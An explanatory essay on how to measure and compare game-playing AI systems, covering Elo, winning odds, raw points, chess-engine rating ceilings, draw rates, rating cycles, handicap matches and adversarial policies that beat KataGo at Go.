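Human-normalised scores put Atari games on a common scale, but they need a human reference score for every game, and one extreme result can dominate the mean. Another approach records only the order in which players finish. *Game Arena* (2026) treats each match-up in Werewolf as a voter choosing between two models, and several voting methods rank the models exactly as Elo does over 31,472 games. The methods agree because the results contain no cycles such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) counts each player in a multiplayer board game as having beaten everyone who finished below them.

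Plomecka and colleagues apply the same idea to ten different games, including chess, poker, a word game and bargaining over a pile of goods. They reduce every match to a win, a draw or a loss, then fit a single Bradley-Terry strength per model to all the results together. They weight each result by one divided by the number of results in that game, so the 28,326 bargaining matches count for as much in total as the 8,838 chess games. In November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the 39 models with a rating of 424, followed by Gemini 4 Argon on 361 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 356. All three had played nine of the ten games.

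This method needs no human tester and no rule for converting one game's points into another's, and an extreme score like the ones in *James Bond* counts as only one win. The ranking of models is also fairly stable. Plomecka and colleagues tried six other ways of combining the games, and each reversed the order of 20 to 31 of the 741 pairs of models and kept at least four of the top five.

Ranking models only by who outscored whom discards the margin of victory. Winning a poker match by one chip counts the same as winning by thousands. In the bargaining game, both sides score zero if they fail to agree, which counts as a draw. A model that accepts a deal worth 7 points to itself and 8 to its opponent takes a loss, although it is 7 points better off than with no deal. The ranking therefore can't reward a model for reaching agreements that benefit both sides.

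The single rating also hides differences between games. In an earlier release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall ratings, 247 and 243. When they played each other, Opus won 54 of 68 games of checkers, *Four in a Row*, *Dots and Boxes* and *Lines of Action*, while Sol won all eight games of chess and 118 of 200 poker matches. Across all the models, the average gap between two opponents is 235 points in a single game but 92 on the combined scale.

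Part of that shrinkage comes from games in which two models' advantages cancel, and the rest comes from the shape of the Elo curve. Suppose model A has 10-to-1 odds of beating model B in one game, a gap of 400 Elo points, and is level with B in another. A's expected scores are 90.9% and 50%, which average 70.5%. The combined fit has to match that average, so it puts A 151 points ahead, whereas averaging the two gaps would give 200.

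Equal weights don't give the games equal influence either. Luck keeps poker results close to even, so the second-best model at poker is 417 points above the worst, compared with 1,459 at chess. Games with more lopsided results, like chess, do more to separate the models overall. A model's rating also depends on its opponents. When Plomecka and colleagues simulated adding each of the top three models to the list, mostly by matching it against close rivals, its rating came out 61 to 71 points lower than in the real results. They also publish a rating for each game, which shows where a model is strong, but those ratings also use only wins, draws and losses. To find out how many chips or boxes a model won by, readers have to check the game records.

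## Choosing between Elo, winning odds and raw points

A graph can show the same game results as Elo ratings, winning odds or percentage scores, and its shape depends on which measure it uses. For example, suppose a chess program gains 50 Elo points every year, about the historical rate that Felten gives for the best programs, and keeps playing an opponent that started at the same rating and never changes.

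| Years | Elo gain | Winning odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57.1% |
| 5 | 250 | 4.2 to 1 | 80.8% |
| 10 | 500 | 17.8 to 1 | 94.7% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 316 to 1 | 99.7% |

The program's Elo rating rises at a steady pace. Its winning odds grow exponentially, by 33% a year, so they rise by 0.33 in the first year and by 4.4 in the tenth. Growth in its expected score seems to slow, from 7.1 percentage points in the first year to 1.7 in the tenth, but this depends on the opponent. Against one that started 500 points ahead, the program's expected score would rise by 1.7 percentage points in the first year and by 7.1 in the tenth, when their ratings become equal.

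Anyone who has one of these columns can calculate the other two, so playing more games wouldn't show which is the true measure of progress.

### Linear or exponential

The 2017 essay that described exponential improvement in games used winning odds to measure progress. Chess programs' Elo ratings had risen in a nearly straight line. Because a rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, steady growth in Elo is exponential growth in strength, which the essay called absolute performance. The arithmetic is correct, but "absolute" is misleading because strength has meaning only relative to other players.

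The essay then compares Atari with chess. Human-normalised Atari scores seemed to rise exponentially over the years, and the essay treats this as compatible with a straight line in Elo. The two are compatible only if Atari points behave like winning odds, so that a program averaging twice as many points as another would get the higher score in two contests out of three. The essay gives no reason to expect this.

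The ratio of two players' average points equals their odds of winning in one kind of game, where each player has a single life and a constant chance of losing it before the next point. Ignoring ties, a player who averages *a* points then outscores one who averages *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. With five such lives, the totals vary less, and a player with twice the other's average wins about 86% of contests, or odds of about 6 to 1. If two programs repeat the same game every time and score 101 and 100, the first wins every contest with only 1% more points.

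*Pong* doesn't fit either, because a game ends when one side has 21 points, so a program's margin can't grow exponentially however good it becomes. Exponential growth in Atari points therefore doesn't show how Elo ratings would have changed over the same years. To find out, someone would have to pair up the programs' games and count how often each program scored higher.

The essay also claimed that progress in image recognition was slowing, but its author later withdrew the claim. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had been levelling off as it approached 100%. When the author plotted the logarithm of the error rate instead, progress from 2010 to 2016 looked roughly linear, apart from a jump in 2012 when deep learning arrived. If the error rate falls from 20% to 10%, then to 5% and 2.5%, accuracy rises by 10 percentage points, then 5, then 2.5. On the logarithmic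 scale the three steps are equal, because each halves the error rate.

Some trends still curve on a logarithmic scale. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, progress slowed on both the raw and logarithmic scales. The best error rate fell from between 0.7% and 0.8% in 1998 to 0.4% within five years, but only to 0.21% within twenty.

### The case for Elo

In his reply to critics on the Princeton CITP blog, Felten defined a second rating, ExpElo, as the exponential of an Elo rating, and granted that it predicts results exactly as well. Anyone can turn a straight line into an exponential curve by exponentiating the measure, and reverse this by taking logarithms, so Felten asked which measure is most natural for skill at a given task. For chess he chose Elo, because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes of equal width in Elo points and adopted the system long before the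 argument about AI.

Equal Elo steps are convenient for sorting people, but they may not be equal amounts of skill. If the federation instead split the range from 1200 to 2800 into ten classes of equal width in strength, everyone below about 2400 would be in the lowest class. The federation's actual classes also cover only human players, so they can't show whether the step from 3400 to 3600 is as large as the step from 1400 to 1600.

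Sami Liedes, a commenter on Felten's post, argued that we only have a ranking of players by skill, so any number attached to them is arbitrary and its growth is no evidence of a trend. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess, but replied that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. That example is weak, because the error rate and its logarithm give different trends on ImageNet.

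Liedes's objection goes a little too far, because results also show how often each player wins. If B scores 64% against A, and C scores 64% against B, the Elo formula predicts that C will score 76% against A. A ranking alone would not allow this testable prediction. In this sense the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C. But the two gaps are equal both as differences in Elo and as ratios of strength, so the results don't settle whether to add such gaps or multiply them.

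In an online debate about chess, one person considered Elo a logarithmic scale that needs converting before anyone compares gaps. The other countered with the example of a player who gains 50 points from daily puzzles and then 50 more from studying openings. It seems right that the two together brought twice the improvement of either one, as they do in Elo. If the ratings are converted to strength, the puzzles add 33% of the original value and the openings add 44%, although each had the same effect on results.

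The same person also imagined three players with strengths of 100, 10 and 1, each of whom takes ten points for every one that the next player takes. Subtracting the strengths gives a gap of 90 between the top two players and 9 between the bottom two, even though the results in the two pairings are identical. Elo is therefore a much better scale for adding up improvements.

Equal gaps in results may not be equally hard to close. In *Sliding-Scale Problems* (2018), Regan, the computer scientist who compares chess ratings with the quality of moves, gives the example of a ten-player tournament that needs to raise its average rating by three points. It can replace a 2210 player with a 2240 player, or a 2610 player with a 2640 player. The rules treat these changes as the same, but the second improvement seems harder to achieve. The Elo scale may therefore not have equal units if "how much better"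 means how much work or talent an improvement takes.

### Where winning odds apply

An interval scale is enough to compare the sizes of two improvements, but not to call one player twice as good as another. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) illustrates this with temperature, where 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10 because the zero is arbitrary. Saying "twice" requires a ratio scale, such as Kelvin, which has a true zero.

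The Bradley-Terry model measures strength on a ratio scale. A player with zero strength would lose to everyone, and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against every opponent, so "twice as strong" has an exact meaning if the model fits the game. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, relay a lottery analogy in which each player holds as many tickets as their strength and a single random draw decides the game.

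However, most useful tasks aren't contests. If one model beats another in 99.9% of coding competitions, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, but Lewis points out that this doesn't make it 1,000 times better at coding. Similarly, a patient wants the right diagnosis and cares only indirectly about how often the doctor outperforms a colleague.

Counting each question as an opponent turns any test into a contest. A pupil who scores 6 out of 10 then has winning odds of 3 to 2, and a pupil who scores 4 out of 10 has winning odds of 2 to 3. Measured by odds, the first pupil is 2.25 times as strong as the second, although the first pupil's mark is only 1.5 times as high. Lewis objects that even a perfect scale for answering mathematics questions isn't a scale for mathematics.

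Winning odds can seem wrong for chess too. The best engines would never lose to a human, however many games they played, so their winning odds would be infinite, but Lewis doubts that they are infinitely better at chess. They do find moves that people miss. But players lose high-level games mostly by making clear mistakes, and engines make none that a human could exploit, which raises their winning odds enormously.

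The odds also depend on how much luck a game involves. The stronger player wins at tennis more reliably than the stronger team wins at football, so 3 to 1 odds in tennis don't represent the same superiority as 3 to 1 odds in football. So neither Elo nor strength can show whether a program has improved more at poker than at chess.

Raw points are the right scale for someone who wants the points themselves. A poker player who wins $20 a hand earns twice as much as one who wins $10, whatever the difference in skill.

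### Will the gap last?

Fogelson and colleagues show how much can depend on the choice of scale. They ask whether AI developers with a fixed budget will catch up with rivals whose spending on computing power grows exponentially. Both groups improve as hardware and methods get better, but the rivals improve faster.

Suppose two chess programs, one expensive and one cheap, start level with the best human. The expensive one gains 100 Elo points a year and the cheap one gains 50.

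| Years | Expensive program against the human | Cheap program against the human | Expensive against cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.9% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The gap between the two programs' scores against the human is widest after about four years and then narrows, but in games against each other the cheap program keeps falling further behind. Either program will soon be good enough for someone who only wants to beat people, and Fogelson and colleagues note that any budget smartphone can now defeat a world champion. Winning a computer tournament still requires the expensive program.

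They prove more generally that if a measure has a ceiling and never falls as computing power grows, the gap on it eventually closes, even when one side's computing power grows exponentially faster. Without a ceiling, the gap may last. For measures that grow smoothly enough, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. Elo has risen with the logarithm itself, which is much faster, so the gap in Elo persists for as long as that trend does. The trend can't continue once programs play perfectly.

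Error rates work the same way outside games. If a program makes a mistake on 1% of steps, it completes a 20-step task without a mistake 82% of the time. Halving the error rate raises that to 90%, and further halvings add less and less. But the longest task it has an even chance of completing without a mistake doubles from 69 steps to 138, and doubles again with each further halving. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI. One checks the program's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in between, while the other wants to hand over longer and longer tasks. Further halvings will soon seem negligible to the first engineer but remain valuable to the second.

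### Skill in units of computing power

Another way to interpret a rating difference is to look at how much extra computing power goes with it. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared the ratings of chess and Go programs with the computing power they used. For chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a tenfold increase in computing power went with 242 more Elo points, and computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. For Go, using data from 1990 onwards, the figures were 246 points and 49%. The Go ratings are less direct because Thompson and colleagues inferred them from the ranks of human opponents and the number of handicap stones, then converted the ranks to Elo.

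They conclude that linear improvement takes exponentially more computing power, and contrast this with the power law that economists usually assume, in which output is proportional to an input raised to some power. The contrast disappears on the odds scale. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, show that if a tenfold increase in computing power adds *c* Elo points, strength is proportional to computing power raised to the power *c*/400:

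strength ∝ (computing power)^(*c*/400)

The straight line in Elo is equivalent to a power law in odds, and for chess the exponent is 242/400, or about 0.6. Increasing computing power tenfold multiplies the winning odds by four, and doubling it multiplies them by about 1.5.

Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law to the Elo ratings themselves. They got an exponent of 0.05 and compared it with estimates of 0.25 to 0.4 for the effect of physical capital on national output. This comparison doesn't work because Elo has no true zero. Just adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the exponent by roughly a third.

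The 2017 essay also claims that performance in games grows roughly in proportion to computing power. If performance means winning odds, that requires an exponent of 1, and the exponents for chess and Go are well below that. Neumann and Gros trained about 2,000 small game-playing programs on *Connect Four* and *Pentago*, a game of lining up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters, and found an exponent of 0.55 for both. Their figure is for computing power used in training, whereas the chess figure is for power used during play. From another researcher's results, they calculated an exponent of about 1.3 for the board game *Hex* on small boards, which means that doubling the computing power gives odds of about 2.5 to 1. They couldn't explain why *Hex* was so different.

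The exponent matters for Felten's larger argument from chess. In an earlier Princeton CITP post, he considered the theory of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines, which then design even better ones. He thought it plausible that designing machines is like chess, so that exponential growth in a machine's intelligence brings only linear growth in its performance as a designer. Intelligence would then grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. After a time *T*, it would have grown about as *T* log *T*, which is only slightly faster than linearly.

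If we measure output by winning odds instead, the rate of improvement is proportional to intelligence raised to a power. If that power is 0.6, as in chess, intelligence grows as *T*^2.5. If it is 1, growth is exponential, and if it is 1.3, as in *Hex*, intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. So Felten's near-linear growth comes from his choice of Elo as much as from the chess record. A feedback loop needs output and input in the same units, and neither Elo points nor winning odds at chess measure the ability to design machines.

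### Old programs on new computers

Later chess programs had better methods as well as more computing power, so the slope of 242 points reflects both. Running an old program on a new computer helps to separate the two. In a 2021 experiment, Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, played 1,911 fast games against Stockfish 13 on modern hardware. It drew 18 and lost the rest, which puts it about 940 Elo points behind, plus or minus 63.

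Subtracting that from Stockfish's published rating gives Rebel a rating of 2689, compared with 2415 on a computer of its own time. Rebel therefore gained 274 points from about 200 times the computing power, or roughly 120 points for each tenfold increase. This is half of Thompson and colleagues' slope. The estimate is rough because the two published ratings come from different lists.

The difference between two programs can also be measured by how much extra computing power the weaker one needs for an even match. Rebel had to examine about 800 times as many positions per move to play evenly with Stockfish 13. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Affordable processors became about eight times faster over the same period, so by this measure the software improved more than the hardware did. The size of the same software improvement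 in Elo depends on the opponents, and was 631 points in the Stockfish team's own matches between versions but 379 on a list with many different engines.

Better methods can also make up for old hardware. Thompson and colleagues cite a study in which a modern program on a 1994 home computer would have reached Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue did so on a supercomputer.

Computing power isn't a fixed unit of measurement either, because the Elo gain from doubling it depends on how much the engine already has. The engine Houdini 3 gained 303 Elo points when it went from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move, but only 79 when it went from 2 million to 4 million. For another engine, Komodo, the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* reports a gain of 107 points from half a second to one second per move, and 81 from two seconds to four. A claim that one program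 is worth 32 times the computing power of another therefore needs to include the speed of the games. The Stockfish comparison used games of 30 seconds or less.

### Thinking time and missing pieces

No finite rating fits a player who always wins, but a handicap can make the results measurable again. By December 2025, Leela Chess Zero, a free neural-network engine, had played more than a million online games starting without one or more of its pieces.

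In March 2024 Leela started without a knight against the grandmaster David Navara and lost 7–3 at fast time limits. It later beat another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, 9½–4½ with the same handicap. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), the improvement came from a neural network trained specifically for these games. Kolby Mcgowan, who generates training games for the project, describes the method in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. The network being trained plays a piece down against another that imitates human play. The two never swap sides, so the trained network learns how to play from behind and how a human is likely to respond.

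Success with a handicap is therefore partly a separate skill. Leela's results when it starts without a knight can improve greatly while its rating at ordinary chess stays the same.

More time helps human players a lot. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old grandmaster, beat Leela 4½–3½ with an extra knight. He had an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved instantly, according to VnExpress' Vietnamese news report *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, had the same advantage but lost 14–2 at blitz, where players have only a few minutes. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that he then lost 9½–4½ with an extra rook. Its author, Larry Kaufman, is a grandmaster who runs the handicap programs on his home computers.

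Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates how much extra thinking time helps human players. In November 2025, Leela played 17 people while starting each game without a rook. The humans had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Its performance rating, the rating that would predict that result against those opponents, was 2321. In blitz games with the same handicap against players from the world's top 50, its performance rating was 2909. Kaufman concludes that the extra time was worth about 600 points to the humans.

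That is probably too much, because the opponents also differed. Leela tends to allow early draws by repetition when the opening goes well for the human, and weaker players accept them. Against the titled players in Jerusalem, Leela's performance rating was 2417, which reduces the difference to about 490 points, though that rating comes from only 17 games.

Even one extra second per move can affect the results of odds games. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela played without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) records that only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, won, by 20 points to 14. Leela's performance rating was over 100 points lower when players had three minutes plus a second per move than at the faster limits. Its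 losses took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra seconds added over a minute to a three-minute game. Most people had also practised at the faster limits first, which may explain some of the difference.

Kaufman estimates that a human needs a rating of about 2600 to score 50% with an extra knight in slow chess, and about 2400 with an extra rook. He values a knight at 3 pawns, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8 at the start of a game. Converting pawns into Elo points would put handicaps and ratings on one scale.

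Regan's data show why that fails. From more than 100,000 moves in games between players rated close to 2000, he found that a player who is one pawn ahead goes on to score about 70%. A rating advantage of 150 points also predicts about 70%, so a pawn is worth 150 Elo points at that level. The rating advantage predicts the same result at every level, but stronger players score more with an extra pawn. Beginners often fail to use it, while for Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, it is close to decisive even against a challenger for his title.

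Kaufman's estimates support the same conclusion. His values for a knight and a rook differ by one pawn, and the players who need those handicaps differ by 200 rating points, at a level well above 2000. But his figures are round numbers from games between an engine and humans, so they are only loosely comparable with Regan's. A handicap describes a difference in skill well when the level of play and the time limit are stated, but it can't serve as a common unit from beginner to champion.

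### Matching the scale to the question

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends checking a graph's units before reading a trend from it, and putting samples of a system's old and new work side by side to show how much it has improved. For games, the choice of units depends on what someone wants to know.

| Question | Scale |
|---|---|
| What share of the points will A take from B? | Expected score |
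| How many points will A take for each one that B takes? | Winning odds |
| Did two upgrades have equal effects on results? | Elo difference |
| Is a cheap program good enough to beat people? | Expected score against a fixed human level |
| Will an expensive program stay ahead of a cheap one? | Elo difference or winning odds between the two |
| How much hardware is better software worth? | Extra computing power needed for an even match, at a stated speed |
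| How much of a head start does the weaker side need? | Handicap that makes the match even, at a stated level and time limit |
| How many chips will a program win, or levels complete? | Raw points |
| How much more skill does one player have than another? | No agreed scale; results give the order and the odds |
| How well will a system do work that isn't a contest? | None of these; measure the work |

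## Where ratings stop measuring playing strength

Elo ratings have no upper limit, but skill at chess does, because nobody can play better than perfectly. In the same 2018 Princeton CITP post where he defended Elo as the natural scale, Felten concluded from this that the long rise in computer chess ratings would soon end. His argument also implies a limit on how far below perfect play a strong player can be.

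### How far below perfect play

Suppose 1% of Alice's moves are wrong, meaning they allow a worse result than the position offered. If she makes 50 moves a game, she errs once every two games on average, so Felten assumes that she plays half her games perfectly. Against a perfect opponent, she scores 50% on average in those games and at worst loses all the others, so she scores at least 25% overall. Her opponent's winning odds are therefore at most 3 to 1, a gap of 191 Elo points, which Felten rounds to 200.

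This estimate is slightly too cautious, because some games contain several errors and so more than half contain none. If each move has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, Alice plays 50 moves without an error 60.5% of the time. She then scores at least 30%, so she is at most 145 rating points behind.

A bigger problem is that Alice's error rate may depend on her opponent. She might err on 1% of moves in ordinary games and far more often against someone who steers her into positions she misunderstands. In his notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday*, Regan allows for this by calling a player "top-class" only if it can expect to score at least 25% against every possible opponent. He thinks the best chess programs may qualify at slow time limits, provided they vary their moves a little so that no opponent can prepare for them. If Stockfish 17 qualifies, no player can be rated more than 200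 points above it, so the limit would be in the 3800s.

Felten's ceiling was lower. Citing earlier research by Regan and others, he put perfect play at about 3600, Stockfish at 3400 and DeepMind's AlphaZero at perhaps 3500. At 50 points a year, ratings could rise for only a couple more years.

Growth did slow, but later than he expected. Computer Chess Index (2026) gives each version of Stockfish three ratings. Between February 2018 and October 2021, the ratings rose by 209, 290 and 365 points, or 56 to 98 points a year, faster than the historical rate. From then until January 2026, they rose by 59, 48 and 105 points, or 11 to 25 a year. Much of the earlier gain came with Stockfish 12 and its neural network.

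The 2026 ratings don't show how close the best programs are to perfect play. Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, rated Stockfish 18 at 3612 in February, with a margin of 11 points, and gave the rival engine Reckless the same rating in March. Both ratings are above Felten's estimated limit of 3600, but ratings on one list can't be compared with a limit estimated on another.

A commenter on Felten's post, an International Master at correspondence chess, suggested a more direct check. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer and stored the answers in tables. A tester could have engines play these positions without the tables and count their mistakes. This would measure how far an engine falls short of perfect play without needing opponents, but only in endgames, and an engine that makes no mistakes there may still make them when more pieces are on the board.

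### What draws hide

When two engines rarely make a losing mistake, most of their games are draws, and the rating gap between them shrinks even if one is much better at chess. How much it shrinks depends on the starting positions. In *UHO 2022 Openings released*, Pohl reports matches between Stockfish 14.1 and KomodoDragon 2.6 at the same time limit, with 1,000 games from each set of starting positions.

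| Starting positions | Draws | Stockfish's score | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, most drawish set | 95.1% | 52.0% | 14 |
| Balanced, average of four sets | 90.4% | 53.7% | 26 |
| White ahead by 1.10 to 1.19 pawns | 57.5% | 62.8% | 91 |
| White ahead by 1.50 to 1.59 pawns | 27.1% | 59.1% | 65 |

In the most drawish set, Stockfish won 45 of the 49 games that had a winner. If it had won all 49, the rating gap would still have been only 17 points.

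Pohl's unbalanced positions come from the first six or eight moves of games between strong human players. Each engine plays each position with both colours, so neither gains from White's advantage. If the advantage is small, both games tend to be drawn. If it is very large, White wins both games and each engine scores one point, which is why the gap narrows again in the last row. The most informative positions lie near the border between a draw and a win, where a slightly better move can change the result.

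The Top Chess Engine Championship, a leading contest between programs, uses such positions. According to a forum post on Lichess, a free chess site, a panel chooses 50 openings for the final match, and the engines play each one twice. If an engine scores 1½ points from the two games, either its opponent lost a drawn position or one of the two engines failed to win a winning position. The post adds that even an advantage of 0.80 pawns would almost always lead to two draws.

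Unbalanced positions make differences easier to see, but they also change what the test measures. In reply to Pohl, Kaufman wrote that testers have to balance wider rating gaps against openings that resemble serious human chess, where players seldom start from a lost position. The choice of openings can also affect how an engine develops. Pohl's *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework* (2021) records that Stockfish's developers began to test every proposed change from his positions. They expected this to reduce draws from about 90% to 50% and to favour changes that help in sharp positions.

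Draws may explain part of the slowdown since 2021. Computer Chess Index starts its games from one of the balanced sets in Pohl's comparison, where about 90% of games were drawn. SCCT (2025), a hobbyist's rating site, reported 93% draws in a tournament whose top four engines finished within 12 points. An engine that drew nine of every ten games against perfect play and lost the tenth would score 45%, which would put it 35 points below perfect play. Ratings from balanced positions may therefore have little room to rise.

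The Stockfish team's own tests show continued improvement. The team reported that version 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17 and won four times as many pairs of games as it lost. Version 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 more and, according to the team, won more than three times as many pairs as it lost. If each pair counted as a single game and tied pairs were left out, a 3-to-1 ratio of wins to losses would mean a gap of 191 points instead of 44.

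Before comparing two ratings, a judge should check the draw rate and the starting positions, because frequent draws can make a difference in strength hard to see. If about nine games in ten are drawn, the judge should repeat the match from unbalanced positions, playing each one twice with the colours swapped, and report the pairs won and lost as well as the rating gap.

### Cycles and copied players

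Elo ratings put players in a single order, but in some games the players have no such order. Suppose three programs play *Rock, Paper, Scissors*. One always plays rock, one always plays paper, and one always plays scissors. Rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper, and paper beats rock, so if each pair plays equally often, every program wins half its games. Elo ratings are fitted to match each program's total score, and equal ratings match it exactly. But equal ratings also predict that paper will win only half its games against rock, when it wins all of them.

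Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, pointed out that copying a player can change everyone's ratings. Suppose a second rock joins the three programs. The two rocks split the points between them, and every program plays every other equally often. Paper now has two opponents that it always beats and only one that always beats it, so it takes two-thirds of its points, and scissors take one-third. The fitted ratings, with rock set to zero, are:

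| Programs in the pool | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two rocks, one paper, one scissors | 0 | +92 | −92 |
| Ten rocks, one paper, one scissors | 0 | +384 | −384 |

With two rocks in the pool, the ratings predict that paper will score 74% against scissors, although paper loses every game between them. With ten rocks, the prediction rises to nearly 99%, even though no program has changed how it plays.

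Ratings can mislead in the same way when players win only some of the time, as real players usually do. For example, A might score 75% against B, B 75% against C, and C 75% against A. If A and C never meet, the fitted ratings put A 191 points above B and B 191 above C, so A leads C by 382 points even though C would score 75% against A. An organiser could put B or C first instead by leaving out a different pairing. Hamilton and colleagues use chains of games like these to prove that ratings can depend on who plays whom.

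Elo ratings provably have a single settled value as long as the games connect all the players and each pair keeps meeting at the same rate. Stable ratings are therefore no evidence that the players have a real order. If organisers instead choose pairings by current rating, as many online platforms do, the ratings may never settle.

A judge can detect these problems by comparing each pairing's result with the score the ratings predict. A large upset over many games, such as a player scoring 25% where the ratings predict 90%, suggests a cycle. The judge should also refit the ratings with only one version of each program, because a leaderboard with several near-identical entries has the same problem as the pool with ten rocks. If the order changes, the head-to-head results are more informative than the ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed another remedy, Nash averaging, which weights opponents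 so that two copies of a program together count as much as one.

### When the players have an order but Elo reverses it

Elo can put players in the wrong order even without a cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) describe a case with three players in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. For example, suppose A scores 60% against both B and C, while B scores 90% against C. A is the favourite against both opponents and B is the favourite against C, so the correct order is A, B, C.

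If each pair plays equally often, though, B scores more points than A. Over one game against each opponent, A's expected total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 points and B's is 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3. Elo ratings depend on these totals, so B is rated about 25 points above A. The ratings therefore predict that A will score 46% against B, but A actually scores 60%.

The formula fails here because it requires rating gaps to add up. B scores 90% against C, which implies a gap of 382 points, and A scores 60% against B, which implies a gap of 70. A should therefore be 452 points above C and score 93% against it. A actually scores 60% against C, so no three ratings can fit all the results.

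Whether this counts as an error depends on the question being asked. B is more likely to win a tournament among these three players, since it scores more against the weakest one. But A is still the better choice for a match against B or C.

Bertrand and colleagues give each player two numbers instead of one: a strength *s*, and a consistency *c*, which describes how reliably the player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. When the players have a clear order, the probability that A beats B is

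1 / (1 + e^(−*c*A × *c*B × (*s*A − *s*B)))

The player with the higher strength is always the favourite, and a lower consistency on either side brings the game closer to even. In the example, strengths of 2.06, 1.06 and 0 for A, B and C, with consistencies of 0.20, 2.06 and 1, reproduce all three results. But this is easy, because two numbers per player can fit almost any results among three players.

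A better test is to predict results that the fit hasn't used. Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the pairings in each set of results, fitted several rating methods to the rest and compared their predictions. In an artificial game made entirely of cycles, Elo's typical error was 28 percentage points, while the two-number method was almost exactly right. In an even mixture of that game and one that fits Elo, both methods' errors were 18 or 19 points, and it took four numbers per player to reduce the error to 5 points.

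The new method also predicted the results of hidden pairings better than Elo, on average, when tested on real games played by programs. It gained most in games with strong cycles, such as Blotto, in which players divide troops among battlefields, and a tiny version of poker. In *Connect Four* and a small version of *Quoridor*, larger models with extra numbers predicted no better, and Bertrand and colleagues couldn't explain why.

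They also fitted the method to the results of 4.7 million human chess games on Lichess and 1.7 million human games of the strategy video game *StarCraft II*. When they kept only pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, the fit gave a clear order with no cycles. *StarCraft* looked less orderly, even among pairs who had met more than 200 times. The chess result comes from strong players who met often, so it may not apply to chess players in general.

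Judges can test a leaderboard the same way by hiding a fifth of the pairings, refitting the ratings and checking how well they predict the hidden results. If a method with two numbers per player predicts them much better, a single rating is leaving out something about how these players match up.

### Opponents built to win

A rating is based only on games against the opponents a player has faced, and the player can do well against all of them while having a weakness that none has found. The best-known example is KataGo, an open-source Go program far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. During training, the new program could use KataGo's neural network to predict its replies.

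The first version of the work, in 2022, included an attack that caused KataGo to pass too early, ending the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Some Go players dismissed this as a quirk of the rules. A later attack did not depend on that quirk. The attacker let KataGo build a group of stones in a ring, then surrounded the ring. KataGo evaluated the group as safe until it was too late to save it. This attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings that made it superhuman.

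The attacker is generally bad at Go and loses to human amateurs. The amateurs lose to KataGo, and KataGo loses to the attacker, so the three form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors. KataGo doesn't meet Regan's condition for a top-class player, because it scored less than 3% against the attacker. His suggestion that the best chess programs would score at least 25% against anyone may be right, but we can't establish that from their ratings against one another.

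Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the study, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. The attack also worked against other leading Go programs that the attacker had never trained against.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences and then trained new attackers against each one. Retraining helped only against attacks that the defender had already encountered.

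| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo trained on positions from the earlier attack | 91% |
| KataGo trained through nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% |
| A new Go program with a different kind of neural network | 78% |

Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. The defenders had learned to handle particular versions of it but still couldn't judge such groups correctly. The third result suggests that the weakness doesn't come only from KataGo's type of network, although the new program also learned by playing itself in much the same way.

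Poker programs had shown a similar weakness earlier. Two-player poker has a strategy that can't lose on average over both seats, whatever the opponent does, and developers try to get close to it. Exploitability measures how far a program falls short of that strategy, but calculating it exactly for no-limit Texas hold'em would take too much computing power. Lisý and Bowling (2017), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found a way to calculate a minimum value for a program's exploitability with little computing power.

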